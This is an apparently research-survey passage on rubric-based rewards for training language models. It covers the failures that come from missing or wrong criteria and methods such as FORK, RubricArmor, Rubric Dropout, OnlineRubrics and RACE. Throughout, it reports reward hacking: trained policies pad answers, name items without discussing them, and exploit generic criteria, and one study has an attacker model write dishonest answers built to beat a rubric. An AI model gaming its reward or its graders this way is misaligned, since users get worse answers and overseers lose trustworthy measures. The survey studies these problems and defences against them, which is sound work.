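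## When the rubric omits or misstates what matters

A more accurate judge can't make up for something the rubric leaves out. If a response to the bicarbonate question met all seven criteria but also recommended a harmful second drug, even a judge that made no mistakes would give it full marks.

Mahmoud and colleagues looked for this problem in the medical run with their stronger training judge, GPT-OSS-120B, which gave much less wrong credit than GPT-4o-mini. The three reference judges compared responses from the starting model and the trained model. They preferred the trained model's response on 85.8 percent of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the starting model's response on 78.4 percent when they didn't.

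The judges without the rubric also rated each response from 1 to 7, both overall and on each of five qualities. The last column shows the change when the same two models answered HealthBench prompts.

| Quality | Starting model | Trained model | Change | Change on HealthBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 | +0.84 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 | −0.42 |
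| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 | −1.38 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 | −0.27 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 | +0.03 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 | −0.24 |

A better training judge reduced the damage. In science, the overall rating fell by 1.65 points after training with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and by 0.31 with GPT-OSS-120B. Even in that best case, the trained model won only 37.6 percent of comparisons with the starting model.

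### Why rubrics mostly list what to include

Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model sort 12,956 criteria from 500 prompts. Presence criteria carried 90.2 percent of the weight and absence criteria 8.6 percent, so on average a response that failed every absence criterion would lose less than a tenth of the available reward. Almost half of the weight was on stating particular facts, such as that plasma volume rises more than red cell mass in pregnancy. Criteria that told the judge to check whether the response's claims were true carried only 3.6 percent.

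The imbalance arises because a good answer to one question contains a limited number of things, but the possible mistakes are unlimited. The rubric writer can list most of the good things in advance. The answer about bicarbonate could give the wrong units, invent a clinical trial, recommend an unnecessary scan or hide the dose among advice about diet, and nobody would think to write a criterion for each. A general criterion like "contains no false statements" covers many of these mistakes, but the judge then has to check every claim from its own knowledge.

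Training changed the responses as this imbalance would suggest. By weight, the share of presence criteria that responses met rose from 27.6 to 42.5 percent, while the share of absence criteria they met fell from 51.6 to 49.6 percent. The largest gain was on safety disclaimers, from 25.6 to 60.4 percent, but the judges rated the trained model's responses as slightly less safe. The average response grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

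This evidence is correlational, as Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge. They compared each prompt's responses at eight points in training with that prompt's average, so that hard prompts wouldn't distort the result. Responses that met more presence criteria tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53) and contain more factual claims (0.44) and more incorrect claims (0.20). Meeting more absence criteria had no relationship with length. Length and presence scores both rose during training, so they would correlate even if something else had made the responses longer.

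Meeting more presence criteria was also unrelated to the *proportion* of claims that were wrong, so the responses may have contained more errors mainly because they contained more claims. This affects the factual correctness ratings in the table, because the judges' scale counts errors. A response with one or two errors gets a 5, and one with three or four gets a 3, so a response three times as long with the same error rate would get a lower rating.

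The HealthBench results don't help to identify the cause either. The declines there were smaller, which Mahmoud and colleagues say is consistent with the greater weight of absence criteria in HealthBench's rubrics (22.5 percent). But the policy never trained on those rubrics, and the judges who gave these ratings didn't see them. A simpler explanation is that responses to HealthBench prompts grew less, to 1.7 times their original length instead of 2.8.

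*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* shows more directly what such a reward encourages. Before any training, the researchers edited a model's answers to 300 clinical cases and measured how the rubric reward changed. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points out of 100. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. Adding a needless high-risk test did not lower the reward, because no criterion penalized it. A policy trained on this reward would gain more by naming relevant items without discussing them than it would lose by omitting its most important recommendation.

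### Judges without a rubric can also be wrong

The comparison by Mahmoud and colleagues shows that two ways of judging disagree, but not that the judges without a rubric were right. Those judges also had criteria, because their instructions listed the five qualities in the table and ranked a short, fully accurate response above a long list with several errors. In effect, the experiment compared a specific rubric for each prompt with one general rubric for all of them, and extra material can easily lower a response's conciseness and relevance under the general one.

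Judges without a rubric can also contradict each other. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports how often two judges preferred an untrained model, Qwen3-4B, to the same model after rubric training, leaving out ties and pairs where the judge changed its mind when the order was reversed:

| Subject | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.6-luna |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Medicine | 65.7% | 93.6% |
| Science | 1.2% | 90.3% |
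| Dialogue | 24.3% | 44.9% |
| Writing | 0.0% | 1.4% |

In science, one judge almost always preferred the trained model and the other almost always preferred the untrained one. The science result from Mahmoud and colleagues is therefore hard to interpret, since it comes from GPT-5.4 alone. In writing, both judges preferred the trained model, so rubric training doesn't always make responses worse.

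The evidence is stronger in medicine, where it doesn't depend only on a judge's general impression. The same researchers scored the models on HealthBench's consensus criteria, which physicians wrote and which weren't used in training. The score fell from 54.1 to 26.0, while the score on HealthBench's conversation-specific criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1. When told "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case, one of which was that the advice to seek care shouldn't be buried in a long text. An AI judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, applied these criteria too, but it agreed with physicians nearly as well as physicians agreed with one another (0.62 against 0.65, on a form of F1).

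These researchers blame the weighted sum more than missing criteria. Training with the weighted sum lowered the model's consensus score from 54.1 to 26.0. When they kept the wording of every criterion but gave credit only for complete groups of related criteria, the score after training was 34.9. When the judge read the whole list and gave one overall score, it was 36.7. Changing how the verdicts are combined therefore recovered roughly a third of the drop, so omissions can't be the whole explanation. But both policies still scored far below the untrained model.

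Their own method, ProRubric, rewrites each group as a short description that ends with a condition under which the group earns no points, such as delaying urgent care. With these conditions, the needless test lowered the score by 5.8 points in the editing experiment. After training with ProRubric, though, the consensus score was 36.8, no better than after training with a single overall score.

### Adding criteria about what to avoid

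If too few absence criteria are the problem, an obvious remedy is to add more or give them more weight. Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, tried both with the same starting model and medical dataset as Mahmoud and colleagues. In one run, they had a language model raise the weights of the existing absence criteria. In another, they added two general criteria to every rubric, requiring that every part of the response be necessary and that every claim be correct. These two criteria are a version of the universal requirement from the RLCF experiments.

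Neither change helped much. GPT-5.4 compared the trained policies with the starting model, using the same instructions as the judges without a rubric in the earlier study:

| Reward | Rubric coverage | Necessary and correct sentences | Wins against starting model | Characters per response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (starting model) | 22.6% | 46.6% | – | 2,432 |
| Ordinary weighted sum | 35.7% | 25.5% | 3.1% | 9,195 |
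| More weight on absence criteria | 36.4% | 24.2% | 8.5% | 9,106 |
| Two general criteria added | 37.6% | 27.6% | 4.3% | 8,457 |
| Judge's overall preference | 27.5% | 47.5% | 65.4% | 3,584 |
| FORK | 32.5% | 53.2% | 68.0% | 3,533 |

With the two general criteria, responses met 34.0 percent of the absence criteria, down from 37.2 percent with the ordinary reward. This is probably because the general criteria are all-or-nothing. A response that cuts a fifth of its padding still fails "every part is needed", so it earns no more than one that cuts nothing.

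FORK, the method that Ryu and colleagues propose, gives partial credit for cutting padding. It splits the response into sentences and calculates precision $P$, the share of sentences that are both necessary and factually correct. It then combines this with $R$, the usual weighted rubric score:

$$r=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Suppose one response has a rubric score of 0.60, and 8 of its 10 sentences are necessary and correct. Its reward is 0.69. A padded response with a rubric score of 0.65 but 9 such sentences out of 30 gets 0.41. The rubric score alone would rank the padded response higher.

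To decide which sentences are necessary, the method takes each criterion the response meets and splits one unit of credit equally among the sentences that address it. If five sentences make the same point, each gets 0.2. The judge then sets a threshold, and sentences whose total credit is below the threshold count as unnecessary.

The 68 percent win rate partly reflects training on what the test measures, since the judge's instructions also stress correctness and conciseness. But the policy also won 84.8 percent of comparisons when Ryu and colleagues used a judge prompt from other researchers. Its rating for factual correctness only returned to about the starting model's level (4.81 against 4.90 out of 7), after the ordinary reward had lowered it to 3.77. The policy did better than the starting model on completeness and safety.

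FORK also makes omissions from the rubric more harmful in one respect. If a response includes a useful warning that the rubric writer forgot, FORK counts the warning as an unnecessary sentence and lowers the reward, whereas a weighted sum would ignore it.

Rubric writers can also choose absence criteria by looking at what a reward already favours. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), a language model examines high-scoring responses for flaws such as padding and formulaic openings, then writes criteria that penalise them. That method corrects preference reward models, but a rubric writer could use the same search to find which of the many possible faults a policy actually commits.

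### When a criterion requires the wrong answer

A rubric can also contain a criterion that is wrong. Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *ImpossibleRubrics*, collected 169 tasks that require a conclusion the supplied evidence can't support. One requires the probability that the drug ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes, given as a single percentage with one decimal place, without hedging and faithful to the evidence. The evidence comes from a 2022 review that found no trials on preventing infection and only very uncertain evidence about hospital patients, so it doesn't support any percentage.

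A Claude Sonnet model wrote a 100-point rubric for this task. It gave 15 points for stating one percentage, 15 for avoiding any language of uncertainty, and 20 for answering "0.0%", on the grounds that no trial existed. The last criterion confuses a lack of evidence with evidence of no effect. The judge applied the rubric as written, so an answer that gave 0.0% scored 100, while an honest answer that said the evidence allowed no estimate scored 36.

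Each task has a certificate, which lists what an honest answer must say and which claims the evidence doesn't support. The rubric writer never sees it. Qin and colleagues test a rubric in four steps:

1. A model writes the rubric from the question and the evidence. Its instructions don't mention that the question may have no answer.
2. An attacker, Claude Opus 5, reads the rubric and writes an answer to score as highly as possible, whether or not it is honest.
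3. A judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, uses the rubric to score this answer and a fixed honest one.
4. An oracle, again Claude Opus 5, decides whether the attacker's answer violates the certificate.

The attack exploits the rubric if

$$J(a^*)\ge J(a_0)\quad\text{and}\quad a^*\text{ violates the certificate}$$

where $J$ is the rubric score, $a^*$ the attacker's answer and $a_0$ the honest one. A rubric that gives both answers low marks is safe by this definition as long as the honest one stays ahead.

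On 150 of the tasks, the attacker exploited 8 percent of the rubrics written by Claude Opus 5, the lowest rate among eleven models, and 26 percent of those written by GPT-5.4-mini, the highest. The type of task affected the rate more than the model that wrote the rubric did. For three older Claude models, the rate was 52 to 60 percent when the evidence was insufficient, but zero when the question rested on a false premise.

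The researchers also selected 45 hard tasks on which the rubrics of at least two of three reference models had failed, and the rates on these tasks ranged from 36 to 98 percent. A crude rubric that rewarded decisive, well-cited answers and penalised hedging had a rate of 64 percent, and the rubrics of seven of the eleven models did no better. Qin and colleagues suggest that specific criteria can guide the attacker by showing exactly which unsupported claim earns the points.

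The attacker never succeeded (0 out of 45) against rubrics that the researchers built from the certificates. This shows that a rubric can reward honesty on these tasks if its writer knows where the trap is. It is weak evidence of anything more, because the oracle uses the same certificates, so the attacker would have to satisfy a rubric while violating the document it came from. A general warning to the rubric writer, asking for rubrics that reward faithful use of the evidence, helped only partly. It lowered the success rate on the hard tasks from 36 to 22 percent for Opus 5 and from 67 to 49 percent for Sonnet 5.

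### How much the rate depends on the oracle

Qin and colleagues then kept the same 45 rubrics from Opus 5, the same attacks and the same judge's scores, and changed only the oracle. The rate was 33.3 percent with Claude Opus 5 as the oracle, 66.7 percent with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 75.6 percent with GPT-5.6-sol. The attacker's answer had scored at least as high as the honest one on 44 of the 45 tasks, so the measured rate depended almost entirely on how often the oracle found a violation.

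Both of the other oracles also flagged all 15 answers that Opus had flagged, which suggests that the Opus oracle's rates of 8 to 26 percent may be too low. But GPT-5.6-sol also rejected three supposedly honest answers that had real defects, such as leaving out a caution that the certificate requires, so a strict oracle may be flagging incomplete answers as well as dishonest ones. In the only human check, which was small, one of the researchers agreed with the Opus oracle on 38 of 40 answers. The benchmark shows that generated rubrics can reward unsupported claims, but it doesn't establish how often they do.

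The attack is also a harsher test than ordinary sampling. The researchers had Claude Sonnet write five answers to each of 18 of the hard tasks without seeing the rubric, which Opus had written. On five tasks none of the answers was honest, but on all of the other 13 the answer with the highest rubric score was honest. A policy in training falls somewhere between the attack and ordinary sampling. It doesn't read the rubric, but thousands of updates push it towards whatever scores well, and five samples approximate that pressure poorly.

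### Attacking a rubric before training

An attacker's answers that exploit gaps in a rubric can be used to repair the rubric. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method of the same name that does this before training starts. In one example, a response correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. The first rubric checks only the name of the capital, so the response gets full marks. The repaired rubric also checks the continent.

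In each round, an attacker reads the task and the current rubric, then writes a response meant to pass every criterion despite a serious fault, and describes the fault. If the response does pass every criterion, a quality judge that can't see the rubric decides whether the fault is real and does substantial harm. If the judge confirms both, a repair model revises the rubric. The method accepts the new version if the faulty response now fails at least one criterion and a reviewer finds that the other valid criteria are still there. It stops after seven rounds, or after three consecutive rounds without a change.

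Rubricon has a similar step, but RubricArmor adds two checks, that the response really does pass and that the repair really does catch it.

Yang and colleagues tested whether scoring with the rubrics identified the better response in nine sets of response pairs, then trained policies with GRPO on 2,000 user requests. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. RocketEval turns the request into a checklist, and ChasingTail refines a rubric by comparing good responses.

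| Rubrics | Better response picked | AlpacaEval, length controlled | Arena-Hard, style controlled | HealthBench-Hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (starting policy) | – | 28.9 | 53.5 | 28.9 |
| Written directly from the request | 70.1% | 30.2 | 54.1 | 29.6 |
| RocketEval | 73.0% | 32.4 | 55.2 | 30.8 |
| ChasingTail | 74.0% | 31.9 | 55.0 | 30.0 |
| RubricArmor | 77.1% | 33.6 | 56.6 | 32.2 |

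Across three policies and five measures of general ability, RubricArmor was best in 13 of 15 cases, though most of its leads over the next-best method were only about one or two points. In the other two cases, the uncorrected win rates of the 7-billion-parameter policy, ChasingTail was slightly ahead. RubricArmor led once the benchmarks corrected for length and style, which the researchers take as indirect evidence of less reward hacking. Unlike Mahmoud and colleagues, they didn't test this directly by comparing judges with and without the rubric. On HealthBench-Hard's accuracy criteria, the 7-billion-parameter policy trained with RubricArmor scored 23.8, below RocketEval's 24.8 and ChasingTail's 24.4.

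The attacker seems to need to write an actual response. The rubrics picked the better response in 71.7 percent of pairs when the attacker only described possible faults, and in 72.8 percent when it wrote a response that met the rubric without a deliberate fault. Describing a fault is easy, and criteria written to catch some of the faults a model imagines would also penalise good answers.

On one benchmark, the repairs raised the average number of criteria only from 4.36 to 4.66, so the rubric doesn't become a long list of things to avoid. The method still depends on the attacker finding the faults that a policy will later learn, because a criterion about the continent won't catch a wrong population figure for Paris. The same model serves as attacker, quality judge and repairer, so a false claim that it treats as true could go undetected in all three roles.

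RubricArmor also searches for bad responses that pass but not for good ones that fail. In the ivermectin case, the attacker could submit "0.0%", and a reliable quality judge would confirm the fault. The repaired rubric would have to fail that answer on at least one criterion it previously met. But the method never scores an honest answer alongside it, so the dishonest one could still score higher.

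## Changing the criteria during training

*RubricArmor* (2026) repairs a rubric before training and does not change it afterward. Other researchers have two reasons to keep changing the criteria while the policy trains.

If a criterion is rewarded at every training step, the policy can learn to exploit it. Yang and colleagues give the example of a policy that opens every answer with a bulleted summary, which earns credit for "well-organized" whatever the answer contains. Each later step reinforces the habit. Generated rubrics also repeat such generic criteria across prompts, so the same trick works on almost every prompt.

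Second, nobody can list in advance the faults that appear only as the model changes during training. In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained a model on a single request for a survey paper about language models that look up documents. Some of the model's responses contained Python code, which few rubric writers would think to forbid.

Neither argument is a reason to change a sound criterion that the judge applies correctly. If a response can earn credit only by recommending a safe dose, designers want to reward that recommendation at every training step. But they don't know which criteria are sound and correctly applied. Researchers have tried sampling criteria from a fixed rubric, adding criteria to it, and training the rubric writer alongside the policy.

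### Leaving out criteria at random

Rubric Dropout, which Yang and colleagues published in August 2026, keeps the wording of the criteria fixed but omits a random share of them, usually 30 or 50 percent, at each training step. It computes the weighted sum from the remaining criteria, always keeping at least three. The judge still marks every criterion in one call, so the method needs no extra calls, and the full-rubric score remains available for monitoring.

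At each step, the method drops the same criteria for every response to a prompt, so responses that meet the same criteria get the same reward. Suppose two responses both meet criteria 1 to 3 of a six-item rubric and miss criteria 4 to 6. If the method drew criteria separately for each response, it might score the first on criteria 1 to 3 and the second on 4 to 6, giving rewards of 1 and 0. GRPO would then reinforce the first response and discourage the second, although they are equally good.

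The case for dropout rests on the noise it adds. Let $\delta_k$ be a response's verdict on criterion $k$ minus the group's average verdict, $w_k$ the criterion's weight, and $f$ the share of criteria left out. If each criterion drops out independently, the response's lead over its group, $u$, before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, has

$$E[u]=(1-f)\sum_k w_k\delta_k,\qquad \operatorname{Var}(u)=f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\delta_k^2$$

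Suppose one response leads by 3 points on a single heavy criterion, and another leads by 1 point on each of three criteria. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being left out, both have an average lead of 1.5, but the variances are 2.25 and 0.75. The reward for a trick that works on only one criterion is therefore noisier, which should make the model slower to learn it. Yang and colleagues offer this as intuition, not as an established mechanism. The same reasoning suggests a weakness in dropout, since a sentence claiming that the response covers everything may win credit on many criteria at once, and dropout would treat that like a real improvement on all of them.

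Near-duplicate criteria are another weakness, because at least one copy usually remains. If each criterion has a 50 percent chance of dropping out, three copies all drop out only 12.5 percent of the time ($0.5^3$). One rubric in the medical data is about the age at which children get nursemaid's elbow, a partial dislocation. Three of its 16 criteria require the response to say that the injury becomes much less common after age 5, and one of these also requires a section titled "Upper Age Limit". A variant called Block Dropout uses a text-similarity model to group such criteria and omits each group as a unit, so all three would drop out about half the time.

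### A slower decline

Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on RubricHub's medical prompts, with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge. Every 20 steps, that judge and a reference judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the policy on 1,000 of HealthBench's harder prompts. Without dropout, both scores rose at first. The reference score peaked at 31.2 percent near step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score climbed to 72 percent. Science training showed the same pattern, with a much steeper fall on 368 questions from the ResearchQA benchmark.

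The table gives the reference judge's scores, with averages for steps 400 to 600:

| Criteria left out | Medicine, peak | Medicine, late average | Science, peak | Science, late average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout helped mostly after the peak, where it slowed the decline but did not prevent it. In science, the score fell 16.4 points from its peak with 50 percent dropout and 21.5 points without it. Stopping the no-dropout science run near step 200 would have given a better policy than training with dropout for 600 steps. But using the reference judge to decide when to stop is expensive, because it costs about 20 times as much as the training judge. The signal that Mahmoud and colleagues compute from the policy's own probabilities is cheaper and might work instead.

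At step 600, the training judge passed almost the same share of the medical criteria with 50 percent dropout (87.1 percent) as without it (87.7 percent). The reference judge passed 52.3 percent with dropout and 48.7 percent without it. Somewhat more of the credit was therefore genuine with dropout, but the reference judge still rejected a large part of it. In science, the gains were largest on criteria that call for analysis, such as comparisons, where the pass rate rose from 41.9 to 55.9 percent. Late in training, responses from the run without dropout were full of repeated headings and placeholder lists, and all of them hit the length limit.

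The 8-billion-parameter policy's 1.9-point gain on medical prompts could be luck. Yang and colleagues ran nearly every setting only once, but they trained a 4-billion-parameter policy twice on the medical prompts with 50 percent dropout. Its late averages were 26.2, which is 3 points above the run without dropout, and 23.1, which is level with it. The 3.1-point difference between those two runs is larger than the 8-billion-parameter policy's gain. The 7-point gain in science is harder to dismiss as luck, especially since dropout also helped there at both smaller sizes.

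Block Dropout beat ordinary dropout in all six comparisons, by 0.8 to 2.8 points. The 2.8-point lead is over the weaker of the two repeated runs. Leaving out too many criteria can lower scores. In medicine, the late average with 60 percent of the criteria left out was 27.7, slightly below the run with none left out, perhaps because the remaining criteria no longer covered everything important.

### Adding criteria from pairs of responses

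Dropout can't penalise a fault that the rubric doesn't mention. Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, start with a human-written rubric and add criteria at every step. Their method, OnlineRubrics, works as follows:

1. The current policy and a control policy both answer the prompt. The control is either the starting model or the policy from the previous step.
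2. OpenAI's o3-mini compares eight pairs of responses and turns differences that the rubric doesn't cover into weighted criteria. Its instructions tell it to look for responses that game the rubric and not to add criteria from its own knowledge.
3. A further call merges duplicates, which leaves about eight new criteria.
4. The judge, GPT-4.1-mini, scores the responses on the old and new criteria together, and GRPO updates the policy.

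The researchers justify adding criteria with a bound on how far an incomplete rubric can misdirect training:

$$\lVert g-\hat g\rVert\le\sqrt{E\lVert\nabla\log\pi\rVert^2}\;\sum_{k\in M}|w_k|$$

Here $g$ is the update that the true reward would produce, $\hat g$ is the update from the rubric, and $M$ is the set of missing criteria. The square root measures how sensitive the policy's probabilities are to its parameters. Adding a missing criterion to the rubric shrinks the sum.

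The bound assumes that the additions are correct, and one of the paper's examples shows why that matters. A user asks how to test for carbon dioxide, and the rubric gives 9 points for mentioning that limewater turns milky. One response adds an unnecessary detail about solubility. Another adds that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide, which Rezaei and colleagues present as a strength that the fixed rubric doesn't reward. But sulphur dioxide also turns limewater milky, so a criterion rewarding that addition would train the policy to make a false claim.

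They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on general prompts for the first three columns of the table and on expert science and mathematics prompts for the last two:

| Reward | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, length controlled | Arena-Hard | GPQA-Diamond | Expert rubrics |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (starting policy) | 30.0 | 28.2 | 50.0 | 34.7 | 33.6 |
| Human rubrics | 46.4 | 28.0 | 52.4 | 36.2 | 39.2 |
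| Human rubrics and universal requirement | 44.4 | 30.3 | 53.8 | 36.6 | 39.7 |
| Human rubrics and criteria from single responses | 48.1 | 29.4 | 51.1 | 33.6 | 40.9 |
| OnlineRubrics, previous policy as control | 55.0 | 30.4 | 56.5 | 38.1 | 41.5 |

OnlineRubrics did best in every column except the length-controlled one, where the version with the starting model as control scored 31.5. Its lead over human rubrics on AlpacaEval shrinks from 8.6 points to 2.4 after the correction for length, so much of that lead came with longer responses. The last column is a useful check because it uses fixed human rubrics with none of the added criteria. OnlineRubrics led there by 2.3 points over human rubrics alone, but by only 0.6 over criteria drawn from single responses. Those responses came from the starting model, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of using pairs from that of seeing what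 the current policy writes.

The two controls did about equally well. If the new criteria helped mainly by catching new faults, the starting model should have been the better control, because the previous step's policy already shares most of the current policy's faults. Perhaps the additions helped mainly by covering general qualities that the human rubrics left out. For a plan to synthesise a chemical from glyoxal, one new criterion is that the response be concise and focused. Another is that it give "specific, precise, and quantitatively justified reaction details", which a response might satisfy with invented yields. A third is that it not switch languages halfway through, a fault a chemist would be unlikely to think of listing.

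### Rubrics that draw on search results

A model that writes rubrics from memory may lack knowledge of what a good research report should contain. Shao and colleagues trained DR Tulu, an 8-billion-parameter agent that searches the web and scientific papers and writes reports with citations. Before training, they run a search for each question and have a model write criteria from the results. These criteria stay in the rubric throughout training. At each training step, GPT-4.1 reads DR Tulu's responses and the searches behind them, and writes up to five more criteria. Positive criteria reward strengths or newly found facts, and negative ones penalise faults, such as copying sources word for word to score well on citations.

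To keep the rubric short, the method deletes any added criterion on which all the responses score the same. Of the rest, it keeps only those whose scores have the highest standard deviations.

Reinforcement learning raised the agent's average on four research benchmarks from 53.9 to 65.6, but changing the criteria during training accounted for little of the gain. In a separate comparison on three of the benchmarks, training with only the initial search-based criteria came within 2 points of the full method, although the gap widened as training went on. Search also had a modest effect. With fixed rubrics, the average rose from 54.7 before training to 56.7 after 500 steps if the rubrics were based on search, and to 55.6 if they were written from memory. Search did make the criteria more concrete, as 56 percent of them stated a specific fact, compared with 22 percent of those written from memory.

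In the Python example, adding a criterion worked as intended. The initial rubric had one criterion, that the response mention the first paper on the technique. When responses included code, the rubric writer added a criterion against it, and responses with code became less common than in a run with a fixed rubric. But the method removes the new criterion once no response contains code, so the code could return.

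### Training the rubric writer too

In OnlineRubrics and DR Tulu, the model that writes criteria doesn't learn. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (October 2026) describes RACE, which trains one Qwen3-8B model both to answer prompts and to write rubrics. A frozen Qwen3-1.7B reads the rubric and gives each response an overall score.

An earlier method, EvoLM, alternates between 50 steps of policy training and 50 of rubric training. When the RACE researchers reproduced this schedule, 27 to 32 percent of response groups had identical rewards up to step 800, and 44 percent did at step 1,000. Such a tie can mean that the responses are nearly the same or that the rubric fails to separate different ones. RACE measures how varied the wording and meaning of the responses are, and treats each group accordingly:

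- If the scores differ enough, the group updates the policy.
- If the scores are close and the responses are alike, RACE discards the group.
- If the scores are close but the responses vary, RACE stores the highest- and lowest-scoring ones as a pair for training the rubric writer.

RACE switches to rubric training when too many groups have high, nearly equal scores, and switches back when the writer stops improving. The writer's reward for a new rubric is

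$$\operatorname{clip}\left(\frac{m}{\max(|m_0|,\,0.05)},\,-1,\,1\right)$$

where $m_0$ is the gap between the stored pair's scores under the old rubric and $m$ is the gap under the new one. Suppose the old scores were 0.85 and 0.75. A new rubric that puts the first response ahead by 0.05 earns 0.5, one that puts it ahead by 0.10 or more earns 1, and one that reverses the order earns a negative reward.

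The rubric writer therefore learns to rank the two responses in the same order as the old rubric, even though RACE stored the pair because that rubric separated them poorly. If the old rubric slightly preferred a padded response to a better one, a new rubric that corrected the mistake would lose reward. The reward calculation doesn't use human preferences or correct answers.

After 500 policy updates, RACE averaged 73.0 on eight benchmarks, compared with 71.3 for EvoLM and 71.0 and 71.1 for two methods with fixed rubrics. The benchmarks cover mathematics, code, reasoning and knowledge, and they have definite answers or tests, so a judge's preferences can't inflate the scores. However, they provide little evidence about performance on medical advice or writing, where rubrics are most needed.

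The changing rubric may not be the main reason for the gain. When every group updated the policy, including those with nearly tied scores, the average fell to 70.8, which makes sense because GRPO magnifies tiny score differences. No reported run filters out nearly tied groups while keeping the rubric writer frozen, so the value of training the writer remains unclear. With RACE, about a quarter of groups still had identical rewards.

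### Objections to changing the rubric

When the criteria change, rewards from different steps are no longer comparable. If the average reward falls from 0.7 to 0.6, the policy may have got worse or the rubric may have become harder. GRPO can still use the scores because it compares only responses to the same prompt at the same step. But deciding when to stop training also requires a fixed test, such as the full rubric in Rubric Dropout or the human rubrics that Rezaei and colleagues set aside. Comparing training rewards between runs can be misleading too. In Shao and colleagues' comparison, a run that skipped the initial imitation stage reached a higher training reward but did much worse on the benchmarks.

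Changing the criteria also takes more computation, except with dropout. OnlineRubrics needs eight comparisons and a merging call for each prompt at each step, plus the control policy's responses. The judge then has to score responses on more criteria. In RACE, updating the policy takes 512 judge scores, and updating the rubric writer takes 1,024 because the judge scores two stored responses with each of 512 new rubrics.

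*RubricArmor* raises a different objection, that a changing rubric adapts only to behaviour the policy has already produced. The delay can be short, as in OnlineRubrics, which applies its new criteria to the same responses that prompted them, before the policy updates. But OnlineRubrics can still miss a fault that both responses in a pair share, which was Liu and Wang's objection to comparing responses.

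The most serious risk is that the rubric comes to favour criteria on which responses differ, even when other criteria matter more. Suppose 15 of 16 responses to the bicarbonate question recommend a safe dose and one recommends the full 780 mEq, while 8 of the 16 use a numbered list. The standard deviation of the scores is 0.24 for a criterion about the dose and 0.50 for one about the list. If both were added criteria and DR Tulu's method had room for only one, it would keep the one about the list. Its permanent initial criteria protect against this only if they already cover the dose.

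Other methods also try to keep the original requirements. Fan and Yoon preserve them when MetaRubric revises its criteria. *EvoRubrics* (2026) trains a policy and a rubric writer against each other, and rewards the writer both for separating responses and for agreeing with a rubric based on human preferences. Another version needs no such rubric, but it drops the agreement reward and so loses the link to human standards.
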